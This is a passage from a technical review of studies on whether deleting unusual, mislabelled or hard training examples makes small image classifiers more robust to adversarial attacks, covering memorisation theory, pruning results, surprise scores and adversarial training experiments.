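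Human labelling errors seem to be closer to the second case. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three people had labelled each image and the majority decided the label. About 9% of the resulting labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. They trained networks until the networks fitted all the labels, then did the same with uniform label noise at the same rates. In both datasets, uniform noise led to higher adversarial error than human mistakes did. For CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

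The images that people had mislabelled also had higher memorisation scores than average, which suggests that many of them are unusual. Experiments with random label flips therefore probably overstate what a developer would gain by deleting the natural errors in an ordinary dataset.

### Why a model may need to memorise rare examples

The main theoretical argument against removal comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which seeks to explain why the most accurate classifiers tend to fit even the strangest examples in their training sets.

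1. Each class is a mixture of many groups. Images of birds, for example, include different species, seen from different angles and in different surroundings.
2. A few groups are common and a great many are rare, so the distribution of group sizes has a long tail.
3. A training set drawn from such a distribution contains many groups that appear exactly once.
4. The learner often cannot work out the label of such a one-off example from the other groups. It gets the example right only by memorising the label.
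5. Some of these groups will appear again among future inputs, and a learner that has memorised the single training example is then likely to classify them correctly.
6. The learner cannot tell which one-off examples come from groups that will reappear and which are outliers that it will never meet again. To benefit from the former, it has to memorise both.

Feldman turns this into a bound. Let n be the number of training examples and α the share of all inputs that belong to a given group. For any learning method,

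expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · E[number of one-off examples it gets wrong],

where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

The chance that a group appears exactly once in training is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1). τ is therefore the average share of a group that has appeared once, which is the fraction of future examples the learner should expect from that group. Each one-off example that the learner fails to fit adds τ to its expected error.

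The bound also covers removal, because deleting an example and training on the rest is another way of learning from the original data. The penalty τ applies if the resulting model misclassifies the deleted example, but not if the remaining examples were enough for the model to get its label right.

If 5,000 groups appear once each among 50,000 training examples, and each makes up 1/50,000 of all inputs, together they make up 10% of future inputs. This is probably an overestimate, because many groups that appear once are rarer than that and got into the training set by chance. Feldman calculates τ for a standard long-tailed distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, so the 5,000 groups would make up about 5% of future inputs.

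In the same distribution, about 17% of the training examples are one-offs. Multiplying by 0.47 gives about 8% of future inputs. In a problem with ten equally common classes, a learner that can only guess on these inputs gets one in ten right, so its error rises by about 7 percentage points. The lowest achievable error in this case is about 15%, so failing to fit the one-off examples increases the error by roughly half.

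Another of his distributions shows why the learner cannot ignore the outliers. Half of all inputs belong to groups with a share of 1/n each, and the other half to far more groups with a share of 1/n² each. A training set of n = 50,000 examples would contain roughly 9,200 one-off examples from the larger groups and 25,000 from the tiny ones. Memorising the 9,200 helps with 18% of future inputs, while memorising the 25,000 helps with about 0.001%. The learner cannot tell the two kinds apart, because each example's group appears only once in the training set. A developer who deleted all 34,200 as outliers would lose a great deal of accuracy, even though most of them contributed almost nothing.

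The same reasoning extends to wrong labels, because a one-off example with a wrong label looks just like a correctly labelled example from a rare group. Feldman shows that fitting the label is still the best policy if it is more likely to be correct than any other, but not fitting it adds less expected error than it would if the label were certain. If the recorded label has an 80% chance of being right and the next most likely one a 10% chance, the added error is 0.7 times as large. When a mislabelled example belongs to a group with many other examples, however, the learner can infer the right label from the others, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can be harmful.

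How much this matters in practice depends on two assumptions. The first is that groups that each make up around 1/n of the data together hold a substantial part of it. Feldman proves that without such groups, ignoring one-off examples adds negligible error, even if there are many of them. Object-recognition datasets with detailed labels seem to have long tails, though the groups that matter to a network need not be ones that people would recognise. The second assumption is that the learner cannot infer a rare group's label from other groups. A network might recognise a barred 7 from plain 7s alone, in which case deleting the barred ones would do no harm. Feldman and Zhang later tested the theory on real images by deleting examples with high memorisation scores.

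### Which examples to keep

Some theorists study which examples are worth training on, usually to save computation. They call deleting the other examples pruning. Advice to "keep hard" examples means deleting the typical ones, and "keep easy" means deleting many of the corner cases.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyses a perceptron, a simple linear classifier. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, so every label is correct. The researchers train a "probe" perceptron briefly and use it to compute each example's margin, roughly its distance from the probe's boundary on the correct side. They count examples with small margins as hard. They then keep some fraction of the examples and train a new perceptron on those alone.

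Keeping the easy examples gave a lower test error than keeping the hard ones when the original dataset was small, but a higher one when it was large. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, which the learner needs first. With plenty of data, that rough position is already clear, and the hard examples, which lie close to the boundary, help to place it precisely. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on subsets of CIFAR-10, so the result may hold well beyond perceptrons.

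Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, derived an exact version of the result for a linear classifier. Let N be the number of input dimensions and P the number of training examples. When P is much larger than N, the best policy is to keep only about 2N examples, all of them close to the boundary. The test error is then approximately

0.23 · N/P,

whereas training on everything gives an error that falls only with the square root of N/P.

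With N = 40 and P = 4,000, the developer would keep 80 examples and discard the other 3,920. The formulas give a test error of about 0.23% after pruning, compared with about 2.4% for the full training set. The 80 best examples to keep lie in two thin bands, one on each side of the boundary and a very small distance from it, so they are not quite the hardest. Keeping the 80 hardest instead gives an error of about 0.27%.

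When there are far fewer examples (P) than dimensions (N), the best policy is to keep roughly the easiest 54% of the examples. Pruning helps only slightly, lowering the error from about 47.5% to 47.1% when there are 100 times as many dimensions as examples. Even this gain depends on an accurate measure of difficulty. In an experiment where the direction used to score the examples was 36 degrees away from the correct one, Dohmatob found that keeping every example worked best.

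These results rest on the strong assumptions that the model is linear and trained with squared error, the inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are correct. The result about keeping 2N examples also requires a perfect difficulty score, so whoever computes it must already know the true boundary. For imperfect scores, Sorscher and colleagues found that, with abundant data, there is no further benefit in keeping less than 24% of the examples if the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off, or less than 46% if it is 20 degrees off.

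For real networks, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by such scores generally works badly when developers keep 30% of the data or less. Even with the best score they tried, Sorscher and colleagues could discard only about 20% of ImageNet without losing accuracy. Pruning by any of the scores made the class sizes more unequal, which reduced accuracy until the researchers partly rebalanced the classes. In a preliminary analysis, they found no substantial differences in how pruning affected the classes, but they did not look at rare groups within a class.

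The assumption of correct labels matters because label quality can change which examples are best to keep. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) considers a labeller whose boundary differs from the true one. If the labeller and the difficulty score are both excellent and data are abundant, keeping hard examples is best. If the labeller is poor but the score is excellent, keeping easy examples is best for any given number of examples, even with abundant data. A poor labeller makes many of its mistakes near the boundary, so the labels of hard examples are the least reliable.

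All these results concern average test error, which can improve without any change in robustness. In the example with N = 40, an attack that moves an input by 0.5 flips the answer for any input within that distance of the boundary. About 38% of Gaussian inputs are that close to a linear boundary through the centre, whatever its orientation. Pruning would therefore reduce the ordinary error from 2.4% to 0.23% but leave robust accuracy practically unchanged, at about 62%.

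Average error can also hide what happens on the hardest inputs. Dohmatob and colleagues collected published results for language models on the American mathematics competition AIME. A model trained on 1,000 selected problems answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the 53.3% of a model trained on the full pool of 59,000. But on the hardest questions, accuracy was 28.4% with 1,000 training examples and 64.9% with a million. These figures come from different studies with different training data, so the number of examples may not fully explain the difference.

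### Why the two main arguments are compatible

The theorems about label noise and the long-tail theory concern different harms, although they appear to have opposite implications for whether to fit the training set. In the theorems, fitting wrong labels raises adversarial error, mainly when those labels are in well-populated regions, whereas in the long-tail theory, failing to fit examples of sparsely populated groups raises error on unaltered inputs.

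Suppose a training set of 50,000 digits contains 5,000 plain 7s, and a typical group with only one example in the set makes up about 0.001% of future inputs. The table shows the likely effect of deleting a single example.

| Deleted example | Effect on clean accuracy | Effect on adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| A plain 7 labelled as a 1 | Little or none, since the other plain 7s show the right label | May remove a weak spot within reach of up to 10% of inputs |
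| A correctly labelled digit that is the only one of its group | May lose the group, about 0.001% of inputs | No gain from removing a wrong label, since the label was right |
| A mislabelled digit that is the only one of its group | Little or none, since the model had learned the wrong answer for the group | May remove a weak spot within reach of about 0.001% of inputs |

Feldman's theory would support deleting the mislabelled plain 7, because similar examples show that its label is wrong. Paleka and Sanyal explicitly connect their result on rare groups to his theory, and the two arguments are compatible for those groups. A learner that memorises all its one-off examples will also memorise some wrong labels, but each wrong label makes only a tiny share of inputs vulnerable. The loss of accuracy from deleting each one-off example is equally small, but the losses add up. Someone who deleted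 5,000 of these examples to remove a few hundred wrong labels could lose accuracy on about 5% of future inputs.

A developer would therefore do better to look at an example's neighbours than at how hard it is for the model. If many similar examples have a different label, the recorded label is probably wrong and deleting the example should be safe. If there are no similar examples, the developer cannot tell from the data whether the label is wrong, so deleting the example is risky.

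Robustness can still conflict with accuracy on a rare group when that group lies close to another class, as the barred 7s did in the earlier example. Deleting them raised robust accuracy but left the classifier unable to recognise any barred 7. Neither theory rules this out. The theorems about label noise do not apply because no labels were wrong, and the long-tail theory predicts the loss of accuracy on the barred 7s but does not cover attacks.

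## Removing corner cases from small image classifiers

Between 2018 and 2021, three research groups left unusual images out of the training data for small image classifiers and measured how hard the classifiers were to fool. Two reported that removal made a classifier more robust. The third found that a classifier trained only on typical images was about as robust as one trained on everything. All three studied standard training, but they chose the unusual images in different ways.

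### The surprise score

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced a score for how unfamiliar an input is to a network. The score compares activations, the numbers a network's neurons produce as they process an input. Two digits can differ in most of their pixels and still have similar activations if the network treats them alike. The distance-based version works as follows for an input x.

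1. Run x through the network and record the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, called the activation trace. Do the same for every training example.
2. Among the training examples that the network puts in the same class as x, find the one whose trace is closest to that of x. Call this example a, and call the distance d₁.
3. Among the training examples that the network puts in any other class, find the one whose trace is closest to that of a. Call this distance d₂.
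4. Divide d₁ by d₂.

Suppose the layer has two neurons, the nearest training 7 has the trace (3, 4), and the closest example of another class is a 1 with the trace (13, 4). Then d₂ is 10. An ordinary new 7 with the trace (3, 5) is 1 away from the training 7, so its surprise score is 0.1. An odd-looking 7 with the trace (6, 8) is 5 away and scores 0.5.

Another odd-looking 7, with the trace (0, 0), also scores 0.5, but it is 13.6 away from the 1, while the digit at (6, 8) is 8.1 away. The score therefore does not distinguish an unusual digit near another class from one that is unusual in some other way.

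The score can also miss mislabelled examples, because it uses the network's predicted class rather than the recorded label. If the network correctly classifies a plain 1 recorded as a 7, the trace probably resembles those of other 1s and the score is low. Removing high-scoring examples may therefore leave many of the wrong labels that worry theorists.

Kim and colleagues used the score to choose adversarial examples to add to the training set; they did not design it for deleting data. They reported that choosing examples with a wide range of scores improved accuracy against adversarial attacks by up to 77.5%. This result doesn't contradict the later removal studies, since adding correctly labelled adversarial examples is a simple form of adversarial training.

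Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, tested how well the score tells unaltered MNIST test digits from altered copies, using 100 networks with the same design but separate training runs. The distance-based score had an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97 for adversarial copies and 0.84 for copies with realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast. These figures varied little between networks. The choice of layer can change the AUC more, and Weiss and colleagues cite a case in which using a different layer of the same network lowered it from 0.99 to 0.82.

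They also tried leaving the most surprising training digits out of the comparison, in case these were noise. With a third of the digits kept, this worked slightly less well than keeping a random third. They did not retrain the network, so the experiment does not test the effect of removing these digits from training, but it shows why comparing against a random subset is useful.

### A modified score for detecting corner cases

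Tinghui Ouyang and colleagues at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology proposed three changes to the score in *Improved Surprise Adequacy Tools for Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (2021).

The first modification measures d₂ from x itself instead of from its neighbour. In the example above, the digit at (6, 8) now scores 0.62 and the one at (0, 0) scores 0.37, so inputs near another class stand out more.

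The second modification deals with pairs of strange examples that have similar traces and so make each other look familiar. Ouyang and colleagues therefore replaced the nearest neighbours with the average trace of each class, though a class average contains little information about the part of the class near x.

The third modification is a compromise. It finds the training example nearest to x in the same class and the one nearest to x in another class. For each of these two examples, it averages the traces of nearby examples from the same class as that example (20 in the experiments). The score is the distance from x to the average for its own class, divided by the distance from x to the average for the other class.

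This change could raise the scores of valid examples from rare groups. Suppose a training set contains five barred 7s with almost identical traces, and the plain 7s are all 10 units away. A new barred 7 would have an original score close to zero because another barred 7 is very close. With the third modification, the 20 nearest 7s are five barred ones and 15 plain ones, and their average is 7.5 units away, so the new barred 7 would get a much higher score.

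Ouyang and colleagues tested the scores on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of metal castings, some of which were defective. They counted a test image as a corner case if the network misclassified it. With activations from the last layer, the third modification had an AUC of 0.9966 on MNIST and 0.9908 on the castings, and did somewhat better than the other versions. The highest-scoring digits had unusual shapes, thick strokes or a strong slant, and many high-scoring CIFAR-10 images were dark.

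These are good results for finding a network's mistakes. The MNIST network misclassified 83 of the 10,000 test digits, and an AUC of 0.9966 means that, on average, only about 34 correctly classified digits ranked above each mistake. But the researchers validated the score on errors made by the network that produced it. The results do not show whether a high-scoring image is rare, ambiguous or mislabelled. The researchers compared their scores with random selection, but not with the network's own confidence, which takes much less computation.

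It is also uncertain how well these results apply to removal, which requires scores for training images. A network usually classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, so the score would mostly rank images the network already gets right.

### Removing surprising images and measuring the radius

In *AI robustness analysis with consideration of corner cases*, Ouyang, Isobe and colleagues (2021) used a surprise-based score to find the training images most likely to be corner cases in MNIST and in a set of industrial inspection images. They deleted those images, retrained the network on the rest, and measured the robustness radius of both the original and the retrained network.

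DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to a flat approximation of the boundary, is a widely used way to estimate the radius. Each step is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²,

where f is the score and w is its slope at the current point. If the score is x² − 4 and the input is x = 5, for example, the score is 21 and the slope is 10, so the first step is −2.1 and leads to 2.9. The next steps lead to 2.14 and then to about 2.005, closing in on the boundary at 2. When there are several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and steps towards the nearest. It finally lengthens the whole alteration by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary.

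To compare networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the length of each alteration by the length of the image and average the results over the test set. For a LeNet trained on MNIST, the average was 0.20 with DeepFool and 1.0 with the fast gradient sign method, so the same network looked five times as robust under the cruder attack. An increase in the estimated radius after corner cases are removed is convincing only if the method comes about equally close to the true radius for both networks.

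According to the abstract of *AI robustness analysis with consideration of corner cases*, removing corner cases can improve robustness "to some extent". The abstract gives no figure for the gain, no effect on accuracy, and no comparison with deleting the same number of random images. This is evidence that removal can increase the radius, but not that the increase is large or justifies removing the data.

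The average radius could also rise for an undesirable reason. In the earlier example of 7s and 4s, deleting the barred 7s moved the boundary away from most inputs because the classifier no longer had to fit that group. Using a surprise score to remove unusual digits near another class could have the same effect.

### Removing images that a model reads with low confidence

The most detailed removal experiments are older. In *Less is More*, Liu, Chen and Chen (2018) used two methods to find outliers, which they describe as images that people find hard to classify.

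For MNIST, Liu and colleagues trained a network on computer fonts, reasoning that a handwritten digit is easy to read if it resembles a printed one. They made 71,400 training images by drawing the digits of 340 fonts in three sizes and at seven angles. The network classified 88% of the handwritten MNIST training digits correctly. The team then deleted every handwritten digit for which the network gave the recorded label a probability below a threshold.

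Their other method, which needs no fonts, was to train a network on the full training set and then delete the images for which that network gave the recorded label too low a probability. They applied this method to both MNIST and SVHN. They could not assemble a reasonable set of standard examples for SVHN because house numbers vary so much in colour, angle and lighting.

The table shows how many images each threshold removed, out of 60,000 for MNIST and 40,556 for SVHN, and how accurate the SVHN network was after retraining. A dash means Liu and colleagues did not report that combination.

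| Minimum probability | Removed from MNIST, font network | Removed from MNIST, network's own confidence | Removed from SVHN, network's own confidence | SVHN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.26% |
| 0.7 | 8,759 | – | 1,226 | 93.68% |
| 0.8 | 9,575 | – | 1,627 | 93.22% |
| 0.9 | 10,872 | – | 2,403 | 92.74% |
| 0.99 | 15,552 | – | 6,148 | 91.30% |
| 0.999 | 21,770 | 3,565 | 12,136 | 89.41% |
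| 0.9999 | 29,382 | 7,583 | 19,178 | 85.82% |
| 0.99999 | – | 14,231 | 26,556 | 85.29% |
| 0.999999 | – | 23,672 | 32,513 | 79.56% |
| 0.9999999 | – | 35,322 | 36,475 | 58.14% |

The images deleted at the strictest thresholds are hard to call corner cases. The font method removed up to 49% of MNIST and the other method up to 59%. In the strictest case, a digit counted as an outlier even if the network gave its label a probability of 0.999999.

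The two methods also removed different images. As the threshold rose, the share of 8s among the remaining digits fell under the font method but rose under the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that handwritten 8s differ from their printed form more than other digits do. The font method might also tend to remove barred 7s, since most fonts print the 7 without a bar.

Liu and colleagues attacked the MNIST networks by applying the fast gradient sign method repeatedly. After five steps, the original network still classified 53.3% of the attacked digits correctly. Removing corner cases from the training data at the strictest thresholds raised this to 82.8% when the font method was used to identify them, and to 92.6% when the network's own confidence was used. All the networks trained on cleaned data were at least 95% accurate on unaltered digits, compared with 99.3% for the original.

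These apparently large gains are hard to interpret. The paper gives the number of attack steps but not the maximum size of the alteration, so the figures are not comparable with robust accuracy in other studies. Accuracy also fell when the attack took more steps, which suggests that five steps were not enough to find the worst alterations.

The results of another attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, are easier to interpret. The attack looks for a small alteration that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. It succeeded against every network, but it had to alter the digits more to fool networks trained on cleaned data. The average length of the alteration rose from 2.1 to 2.55 (21%) with the font method and to 2.63 (25%) with the other method. The attack also needed larger alterations on SVHN.

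Removing corner cases lowered accuracy much more on SVHN than on MNIST. Removing 3% of the training images lowered it by about 0.6 percentage points, and removing about 30% lowered it from 94.26% to 89.41%, nearly doubling the number of errors. When only 10% of the images remained, the network trained on them had 58.14% accuracy.

Liu and colleagues conclude that outliers help a network generalise but make it less robust. They suspect that the network extends its decision boundary to include the outliers and, because outliers are few, also includes adversarial examples. This explanation is speculative but compatible with the long-tail theory, which predicts that unusual examples help a network classify similar future inputs.

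### Using the cleaned network as a detector

Liu and colleagues also used the difference between the original and cleaned networks to detect attacks. Both networks usually give similar probabilities for an unaltered digit, but their answers often diverge on an attacked one. The researchers measured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) ),

where P(i) and Q(i) are the probabilities that the original and cleaned networks give to class i.

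Suppose the original network gives a digit a 99% chance of being a 7 and a 1% chance of being a 1. The divergence is about 0.003 if the cleaned network gives 98% and 2%, and about 0.64 if it gives 50% and 50%. On MNIST, Liu and colleagues flagged any image with a divergence above 0.0068, which left 98% of unaltered digits unflagged.

They then combined the detector with the cleaned network from the font method. The cleaned network classified any image the detector did not flag. The system succeeded on an attacked image if it flagged the image or classified it correctly.

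| Attack steps | Attacked images flagged | Attacked images missed | Missed images classified correctly | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.80% | 66.20% | 99.84% | 99.89% |
| 10 | 85.47% | 14.53% | 72.72% | 96.03% |
| 15 | 96.31% | 3.69% | 1.71% | 96.37% |

The 99.84%, 72.72% and 1.71% figures cover only the images that the detector missed. On all attacked digits, the cleaned network's accuracy was 82.8% after five steps. If the 82.8% comes from the same attacked images, the cleaned network classified only about half of the flagged images correctly. The missed images were much easier for it to classify, probably because the attack had not yet changed them enough to make the two networks disagree.

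After 15 steps, the detector missed few images, but the cleaned network got almost all of those wrong. The high overall success rate at that point therefore comes almost entirely from detection and is not evidence that the cleaned network had become robust. The system also handled only 94.8% of unaltered digits correctly, fewer than the original network did alone.

Removing more training images sometimes made detection worse. On SVHN, the detector caught 94.67% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks at the lowest attack strength after the researchers removed 2,403 training images, but only 83.22% after they removed 12,136. They attribute the decline to overfitting on the smaller training set. The SVHN detector also rejected about 6% of unaltered images.

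A more serious concern is that the attacker did not know about the detector. Liu and colleagues gave the attacker full access to both networks, but each attack targeted only one of them. An attacker who knew that the detector compares the two networks' outputs could search for an alteration that makes both give the same wrong answer with similar probabilities. The divergence would then be small, and the detector would miss the attack. Liu and colleagues left this test for future work, although they cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten other detection methods.

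### Training only on typical images or only on outliers

In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) ranked images by how much an attack had to alter them to change a network's answer, and treated those that needed the smallest alterations as outliers. They then trained new networks, each on 5,000 images with similar ranks, and measured the average alteration needed to fool each network. They measured the size of an alteration by the largest change to any pixel.

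On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, networks trained on typical images were about twice as robust as those trained on outliers, but only about as robust as a network trained on the full dataset. On MNIST, networks trained on typical images and on outliers did not differ significantly in robustness.

The first comparison shows that the choice of examples matters even when their number stays the same, but it does not show that deleting outliers from a full dataset helps. The typical sets contained only about a tenth of the data, so a gain from leaving out the outliers may have offset a loss from having fewer images. Comparing the typical sets with 5,000 random images would have helped separate the two effects.

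The effect on accuracy depended on the dataset and on how many images the researchers kept. On MNIST, training on the 5,000 strongest outliers gave nearly 99% accuracy, more than training on typical digits. On CIFAR-10, the best set of 5,000 began at the 60th percentile of typicality and gave 77% accuracy. Once the researchers kept more than about 20,000 CIFAR-10 images or 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, favouring outliers gave higher accuracy than favouring typical images. Sorscher and colleagues later found a similar switch, in which hard examples become more useful as data become plentiful.

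When networks trained on typical images lost accuracy, the drop was almost entirely on atypical test images. Someone who tested such a network mainly on typical images could easily miss the drop.

Carlini and colleagues also found that many of the outliers in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST seemed misleading or ambiguous, and that several had wrong labels. They classed about 10% of the 5,000 strongest outliers as "memorized exceptions", images that a network can be confident about only if it learns them as special cases.

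To find these exceptions, Carlini and colleagues compared several scores, including one from privacy-preserving training, which limits how much a network can learn from any single example. Images that ranked low on this score but high on others were of a different kind. They belonged to rare but otherwise clear groups, including all the MNIST 1s with serifs. A developer who deleted every image with a low privacy-based rank would delete those 1s too. The researchers rejected a score based on when a network learns an example, because the ranking changed with the network's design.

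### How strong the evidence is

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that removing corner cases can make a classifier harder to fool. However, they compared the cleaned networks only with networks trained on all the data, and did not include a control in which they deleted the same number of random images. Their results therefore do not show how much of the gain, or of the loss on SVHN, was due to the particular images removed and how much to the smaller training set.

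They also trained only one network for each threshold, so small differences between neighbouring rows of the table may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall decline in SVHN accuracy, which is large and steady. Repeating the training several times would have made the increases of 21% and 25% in the necessary alterations easier to judge.

MNIST is also an unusually favourable dataset for removal. Its images vary little, and Feldman and Zhang found that memorisation matters much less on MNIST than on ImageNet, so deleting unusual digits should reduce accuracy relatively little. The loss of accuracy was already substantial on SVHN, which also consists of digits. A classifier for 1,000 kinds of object may therefore lose more accuracy than one for handwritten digits when a third of its training images are removed.

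The robustness results from all three groups come from small images or a narrow inspection task. Carlini and colleagues scored ImageNet images for typicality but did not test whether training on the typical ones made a classifier more robust. Sorscher and colleagues pruned ImageNet, but their results concern accuracy.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) pruned hard examples from CIFAR-10 partway through training. In networks with standard training, pruning improved accuracy on unaltered images, but they did not attack those networks in that comparison, so the result does not replicate the earlier robustness findings. They measured accuracy under attack in networks with adversarial training, where pruning produced a larger improvement.

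## Removing hard examples from adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a network to versions of its training images altered to fool it, and it leaves some unusual images unfitted even if nobody removes them. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training digits. A network with standard training then reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. An adversarially trained network failed to reproduce 997 labels, 994 of which had been randomised.

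About 9,000 of the 60,000 training digits received random labels. Around one in ten of these would be right by chance, which leaves about 8,100 wrong labels. The adversarially trained network fitted nearly all the correct labels, but it also fitted about 88% of the wrong ones, so adversarial training is a poor substitute for cleaning the data.

An adversarially trained network can also fail to fit rare groups in its training data. In CIFAR-10, the training images that only the adversarially trained network misclassified had higher memorisation scores than is typical for their class. Sanyal and colleagues also found pairs of very similar images, one from the training set and one from the test set, that a standard network classified correctly and an adversarially trained one did not. They picked these pairs by hand, so the pairs do not show how common the problem is. As they increased the size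 of the attack used in training, one network's clean accuracy fell from 95.25% to 81.62% on test images and from 99.98% to 86.03% on training images. They attribute part of this loss to rare examples that the network failed to fit.

In a simpler experiment, the data formed large and small discs in a plane. Standard training fitted every disc but put the boundary very close to many of them. Adversarial training left more space around the large discs but misclassified the small ones. Similarly, the best boundary for the 7s and 4s protected the common 4s but misclassified the barred 7s.

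### The effect of atypical examples on typical ones

With enough training, a large network can fit nearly all its unusual examples, even under attack. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, studied how this affects accuracy on other images. They called a CIFAR-100 training image atypical if its memorisation score was above 0.15 and typical if it was below 0.02. About 40% of the training set was atypical. A test image was atypical if classifying it correctly depended heavily on an atypical training image.

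Researchers trained networks on all the typical images plus none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, as in the experiments below unless stated otherwise. On typical test images, a ResNet18's clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85% and its robust accuracy from 52% to 44% when all the atypical images were added to the training set. A larger training set usually improves accuracy, so the decline probably came from the kind of images added.

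The atypical examples helped on atypical test images only when those images were unaltered. As training went on, clean accuracy on these images rose to about 40%, while robust accuracy stayed near 10%. The same happened with a larger network, even though it classified almost all the atypical training images correctly under attack. Xu and colleagues point out that robustness takes more examples to learn than clean accuracy does, and that an atypical image may have only one or a few similar images in the training set.

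They attribute the harm to typical images to some atypical examples that look like members of another class. For example, one plate in CIFAR-100 closely resembles an apple. If a network learns that anything with those features is a plate, it will struggle to tell apples from plates. The plate's label is correct, so a search for label errors would not find it.

The harm did not appear in standard training, where a network trained with all the atypical examples was slightly more accurate on typical CIFAR-100 test images than one trained without them. Xu and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely more on meaningful visual features, so they memorise the plate's apple-like appearance along with its label. A standard network can presumably memorise the label from some faint detail that ordinary apples lack.

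As evidence, they report that the average distance between the network's internal representations of typical images from different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when they included all the atypical examples. Their printed formula measures similarity instead of distance, which would reverse the meaning of this result. The formula is probably a mistake, because the measure rises throughout standard training, as a distance between classes should.

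These comparisons also come from the end of training, when the harm is greatest. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained on all the images and kept the network from the point where robust accuracy was highest. On typical test images, it had 90.6% clean accuracy and 59.0% robust accuracy, compared with 52% robust accuracy when they left out the atypical examples and trained to the end. The training schedules differed, so the comparison is rough, but stopping at the right time may matter at least as much as deleting examples.

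### Hard examples and robust overfitting

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then declines while accuracy on the training images keeps improving. Researchers call this robust overfitting. To investigate its cause, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average loss under attack. The network fitted the easy images first. Its robust accuracy on test images fell later, as its loss on the hardest images began to drop quickly.

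They then trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest images, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 chosen at random. Adversarial training on the easiest images showed no late decline, while training on the hardest failed. Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison at several attack sizes. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Attack size | Easiest 10,000: clean accuracy | Easiest 10,000: robust accuracy | Hardest 10,000: clean accuracy | Hardest 10,000: robust accuracy |
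|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest ones for standard training but nearly useless for adversarial training at the largest attack size. They can still help when the training set also contains easier images. When Liu, Huang and colleagues started with the easiest images and added progressively harder ones, the harder images improved robustness as long as training was stopped early.

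### Why attacks make hard examples harder

Lee and colleagues score an example's difficulty by counting how often the network misclassifies it during training, usually over the first 90 passes through the data. Like similar scores, this count does not distinguish between rare, ambiguous and mislabelled examples.

They prove that an attack widens the gap between hard and easy examples in a linear classifier. Suppose that an example lies at a distance d from the boundary, on the correct side, and that the classifier gives the right class the probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If all inputs have about the same length, the example's influence on the next training step is proportional to σ(−d). An attack of size ε reduces the distance to d − ε. For a hard example at distance d₁ and an easy one at a larger distance d₂, the theorem states that

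σ(−(d₁ − ε)) − σ(−(d₂ − ε)) > σ(−d₁) − σ(−d₂),

provided that ε is positive and smaller than (d₁ + d₂)/2.

With d₁ = 1, d₂ = 4 and ε = 1, the attack raises the hard example's influence from 0.27 to 0.50 and the easy one's from 0.02 to 0.05, so the gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.45. Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real networks, where larger attacks greatly increased the error on hard examples but barely changed it on easy ones.

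The researchers use a second model to show that deleting hard examples would help, since the theorem does not show this. In this model, ordinary examples have a feature that survives attacks. Hard examples instead have a feature that identifies the label reliably in training but only weakly on new inputs. With m ordinary and n hard training examples, adversarial training weights the two features in the ratio m to n, so adding hard examples shifts weight away from the feature that survives attacks. Robust accuracy then falls on both kinds of input, while clean accuracy falls on ordinary inputs and rises on hard ones.

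This conclusion follows largely from the assumption that hard examples contain nothing a network could use robustly. Lee and colleagues tested the assumption by leaving the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images out of adversarial training. The network's robust accuracy on those images was about 0%, compared with up to 100% when it had trained on them. The result fits the assumption but is not very surprising, since the score had selected images that networks persistently get wrong. They also acknowledge that real examples may not divide neatly into two kinds.

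### What removal does to robust and clean accuracy

In their main removal experiment, Lee and colleagues removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They attacked the trained networks with Adaptive Auto Attack, a stronger test than ordinary PGD.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
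| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

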